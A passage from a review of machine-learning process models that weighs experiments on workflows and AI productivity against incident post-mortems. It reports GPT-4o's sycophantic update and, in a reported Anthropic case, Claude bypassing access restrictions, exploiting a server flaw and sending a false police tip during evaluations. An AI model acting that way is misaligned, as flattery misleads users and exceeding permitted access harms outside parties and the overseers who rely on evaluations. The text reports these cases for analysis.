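The average workflow score rose from 5.67 to 7.78, and more experienced participants improved more. Scores on the questions about methods did not improve significantly. A participant could therefore put "choose a metric" in the right place and still choose a bad metric. Similarly, a team can complete CRISP-DM's evaluation phase with an unsuitable criterion, such as 97% accuracy.

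Everyone used mlguide second, so some of the improvement may have come from more time and a second look. Detjen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits what they can conclude about causes.

The result for the method questions is weak evidence that the tool has no effect on them. Detjen and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect a small effect of *d* = 0.3, where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The usual approximation for an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a before-and-after comparison is

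*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Reliably detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3 would take 87 people. With 18, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in people's choices.

### Datasheets and ethical problems

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains how people collected it, what it contains and which uses to avoid. Companies often write datasheets late or not at all, but an experiment can test whether datasheets help the people who receive them. For the dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers, some of them students, a jewellery chain's request for a system to recognise known thieves and detect suspicious behaviour. The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of 171 photographs, and Boyd asked them to think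 aloud. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people.

Boyd randomly gave 11 of the engineers a datasheet as well. Seven of them raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the 11 engineers who raised a problem would have done so with or without a datasheet, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

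The recordings give better evidence that the document helped. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading it. One reached a passage about confidentiality and asked whether the people in the photographs had given permission. But Boyd had written an unusually candid datasheet, acknowledging in its ethics section that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white. A team describing its own data might be less frank.

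Boyd then interviewed the engineers and ended by asking directly about ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interview, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one. The only engineer who never named any had been given a datasheet but had not read it. Eleven of the 23 engineers named a problem only in the interview, so they could recognise one but had not brought it up while working. A direct question in a project checklist might therefore work as well as a datasheet, although Boyd did not compare the two.

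The engineers who noticed the imbalance differed on how to correct it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, while others wanted equal numbers from each group or the same proportions as the US population. Two wanted whatever mix would make the system similarly accurate for everyone. Each approach would lead to a different dataset, but all would count as data preparation.

### One question, 29 answers

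Experienced researchers also make different choices when they have the same data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About 62% of the analysts had doctorates. Every team received the same records, which covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

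Each team expressed its answer as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players were more likely to get red cards, by a statistically significant margin, and nine found no significant relationship.

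If players with very light skin received 100 red cards in 10,000 appearances, players with very dark skin would receive 89 over the same number of appearances according to the lowest estimate, 131 according to the median and 287 according to the highest.

The teams had to decide, for example, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and how to handle referees who give more cards than others. They used 21 different combinations of such factors. The teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final analyses, but their results still differed. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their earlier beliefs, nor the quality ratings they gave one another explained the differences in results.

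The organisers had chosen the question and collected the data, so the 29 teams differed only in data preparation and modelling. All of them could have followed CRISP-DM perfectly and still reached different results, because a process model of this kind names these phases but leaves the choices within them open.

The comparison with machine learning is limited because the football teams were estimating a relationship whose true size nobody knows, while a team predicting defective castings can test its models on held-out parts. Testing would expose some poor choices, provided the teams agreed on the test data and the measure of success, but it would not help with choices such as whether to count a missed defect as worse than a false alarm.

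Differences between teams also make process models hard to test. Suppose that project scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of one point, and that CRISP-DM raises the average score by half a point. For an 80% chance of detecting this, an experiment would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63

teams for each method. Saltz and colleagues had four.

### Measured speed and felt speed

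Many people who build coding agents told Lyu and colleagues that these tools had made programming faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested a similar belief in a randomised trial. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on large, well-known software projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

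The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug.
2. The developer predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. The researchers used the equivalent of a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that task.
4. The developer did the work, made any changes that a reviewer requested, and recorded the time it took.

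The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so AI could not make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting one task into several.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

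The developers recorded their own times, but they did so after each task instead of estimating the overall effect from memory. They were wrong about whether a tool had saved time at all, which is a reason for caution about interviews and surveys on time use.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). In those results, a negative figure means that AI saved time.

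| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Between 30 and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Some people declined to take part for the same reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

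Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR therefore considers this design unreliable for measuring the size of the effect, but its *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models do speed developers up.

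### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers and software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be accurate, because people take on different work when AI makes that work easier. An analyst at the foundry might use AI to finish eight hours of data cleaning in four, then spend the other four hours on a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours to build by hand. That is 28 hours of work in eight, or 3.5 times the speed. But if the dashboard is only as useful as two more hours of cleaning, the day's work is worth ten hours instead of eight, or 1.25 times as much.

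The value figures may still be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

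### Phases left out of the experiments

| Experiment | Work it tested | Work it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Saltz and colleagues | Choosing questions with a client, preparing and analysing data, reporting results | Outside approval, live deployment, monitoring |
| Detjen and colleagues (mlguide) | Ordering the steps of a workflow and choosing methods | Setting the aim, carrying out the plan, deployment, monitoring |
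| Boyd | Examining unfamiliar data and planning what to do next | Training, testing and deploying a model |
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Preparing and modelling data that somebody else had collected | Choosing the question, collecting data, deployment |
| Becker and colleagues, and METR's second trial | Completing software tasks that the developer had already defined | Setting a project's aim, preparing training data, monitoring a model |

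The METR trials come closest to normal professional work, but they concern software development in general. A team that writes code faster may reach the modelling phase sooner without choosing a better target or noticing that its data are incomplete.

None of these experiments included CRISP-ML(Q) or tracked a machine-learning model after deployment, so they can't show whether CRISP-ML(Q)'s separate monitoring phase is worth the effort. Some of the data problems that Sambasivan and colleagues heard about took two or three years to appear, much longer than a 12-week course.

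## Incident reports and outside reviews of AI developers

The experiments did not cover live systems, but when a live system fails, the company sometimes describes the failure in a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong, when and why. Post-mortems can show which checks a team had, what those checks found and who decided to go ahead anyway.

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

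Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions, asked experienced staff to talk to it, tested its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding it.

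Results on the fixed tests were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly report flattery. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update, mainly because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI thinks the problem came from combining several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. This is what one would expect from Sculley and colleagues' argument about entanglement. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

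The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a bias with the training. If users approve of 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones, training on their ratings will push the model towards flattery, and the A/B test will then show an improvement of up to ten percentage points. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on what users liked or on questions written in advance.

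OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe testing it by retraining the model without the new reward. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator suggested that ChatGPT's hidden instructions could have caused the flattery. He claimed to have obtained the versions from before and after the withdrawal, and pointed to differences between them. But OpenAI had changed those instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the differences may have come from that fix.

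Monitoring worked better than evaluation had. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release and began restoring the old version on the Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. By then the update had reached all of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts their number at 500 million a week. By contrast, some engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study took months to complete a full release. OpenAI had expected its update to be subtle and didn't announce it.

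The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when scores are good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, which its staff call "vibe checks".

### Three server faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers were getting worse. The models had not changed, but Anthropic had introduced three faults into the software and servers that run them. The company described these faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied some of the dates from the company's status page at the time.

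| Fault | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, increasing from 29 August |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer | From 25 August, for up to about a week |
| An error in choosing the next word | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and some from Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 5 September |

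The third fault came from a code cleanup. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the server then picks from the most probable ones. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024 because the servers sometimes dropped the most probable word. In August they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper error. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues had refused to remove old rules for fear of this kind of surprise.

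Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. According to the post-mortem, the evaluations missed what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

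The routing fault was also hard to detect because it initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. A model that normally answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly would score about 89.3% if eight of the questions went to the wrong server and all eight failed. Two runs of the same test would typically differ by 1.3 points through chance alone, so nobody would notice the drop.

In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Even then, if the wrong servers still answered 80% of questions correctly, the overall score would be 88.4%, only slightly outside the usual variation. Individual users could be affected much more than average, because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server.

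The jump on 29 August followed a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. Complaints rose the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. Comparing live inputs with the training data, as CRISP-ML(Q) recommends, would not have revealed this fault, because the inputs were normal.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, records that staff discovered as late as 12 September that one fault also affected an older model, Opus 3. The company corrected the routing and replaced the faulty method of choosing words with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Testing a model only before release can't detect a fault that begins later in the servers. The company also planned more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live system.

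### Tests that reached real websites

When a test gives an agent access to the live internet, a failure can affect more than the test result. Process models don't account for this, because they put evaluation before deployment on the assumption that failing a test leads only to a bad score. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, during both testing and everyday use by staff.

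Claude got around token or fee requirements for some data, and restrictions on the tool it used to fetch web pages. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real site.

Anthropic found these cases in a review it began in July. One was a false tip about a murder, sent to the Philadelphia police, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The tests evidently left records that let staff reconstruct what had happened, but nobody was checking them closely enough to notice at the time.

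Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could supervise them better. This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use agents. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but outsiders mostly can't check this because it did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

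### A sepsis model that hospitals bought

Epic, which sells software for patient records, also supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model with data from three health systems and tested it before selling it. The critical report came from a customer, the University of Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 stays there.

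The researchers measured the AUC of Epic's sepsis model, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It therefore missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

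The timing of the scores explains some of the difference. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they also included scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80. By then doctors may already have started treatment, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. This is similar to the leakage from the foundry's repair code.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before using it. Tuning the alert threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic revised the model in 2022. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reported that the company had stopped using antibiotic orders as an input and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

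### Why published failures are a biased sample

The Michigan researchers could contradict Epic because their hospital held the patients' records. Users of ChatGPT and Claude had only their own conversations, so they had to rely on each company's explanation. For example, some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality because of demand. Anthropic denied ever doing so, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company could test it.

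Both AI companies published their 2025 accounts after users had complained in public. Companies are under much less pressure to explain faults that users don't notice, so post-mortems probably under-represent them. Companies also choose how much to disclose. Willison called OpenAI's first statement about the flattery "relatively thin", and compared the longer one, published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage.

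A post-mortem also describes one bad release and leaves out the good ones that looked similar beforehand. If expert testers felt uneasy about 20 of a company's updates and three of those turned out badly, a post-mortem about one of the three would make it seem obvious that the company should have listened. But a rule of stopping whenever testers are uneasy would also have delayed 17 good updates. The rule might still be worth having, but judging it requires knowing how often testers had doubts about earlier updates, which OpenAI doesn't report.

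The dates and technical details in these accounts are more reliable than the lessons. Anthropic's staff wrote the incident log entries while they were still investigating, so the entries are less likely to be distorted by hindsight. The companies published their accounts when the proposed remedies were still plans, so the accounts can't show whether the remedies worked.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

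An outside reviewer can examine a company's work before anything has visibly failed. METR, which ran the trials of AI-assisted programming, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had already criticised the company's attempts to answer this question. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions.

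The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the new review from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the reviewers did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

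Bot Mutiny concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

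Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. The reviewers are confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the change, but they describe the 80% estimate as very uncertain.

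Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

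That is better than silent editing, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

The review still revealed an estimate that Anthropic's public self-assessment had obscured. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions can be accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a smaller number.

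The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Who now does the work

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work.

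At Anthropic, AI now seems to do much of the programming that the modelling phase of CRISP-ML(Q) requires. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, for which somebody has already decided what counts as a good answer. The failures at OpenAI and Epic came largely from mistakes in that decision. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and Epic's test made the model look better at early warning than it was. Faster programming would not have corrected either mistake, and it gives people less time to notice later ones. The models in Anthropic's August report dated from 15 July, and METR published its review of the report on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks would bring as much progress as 32 weeks used to.
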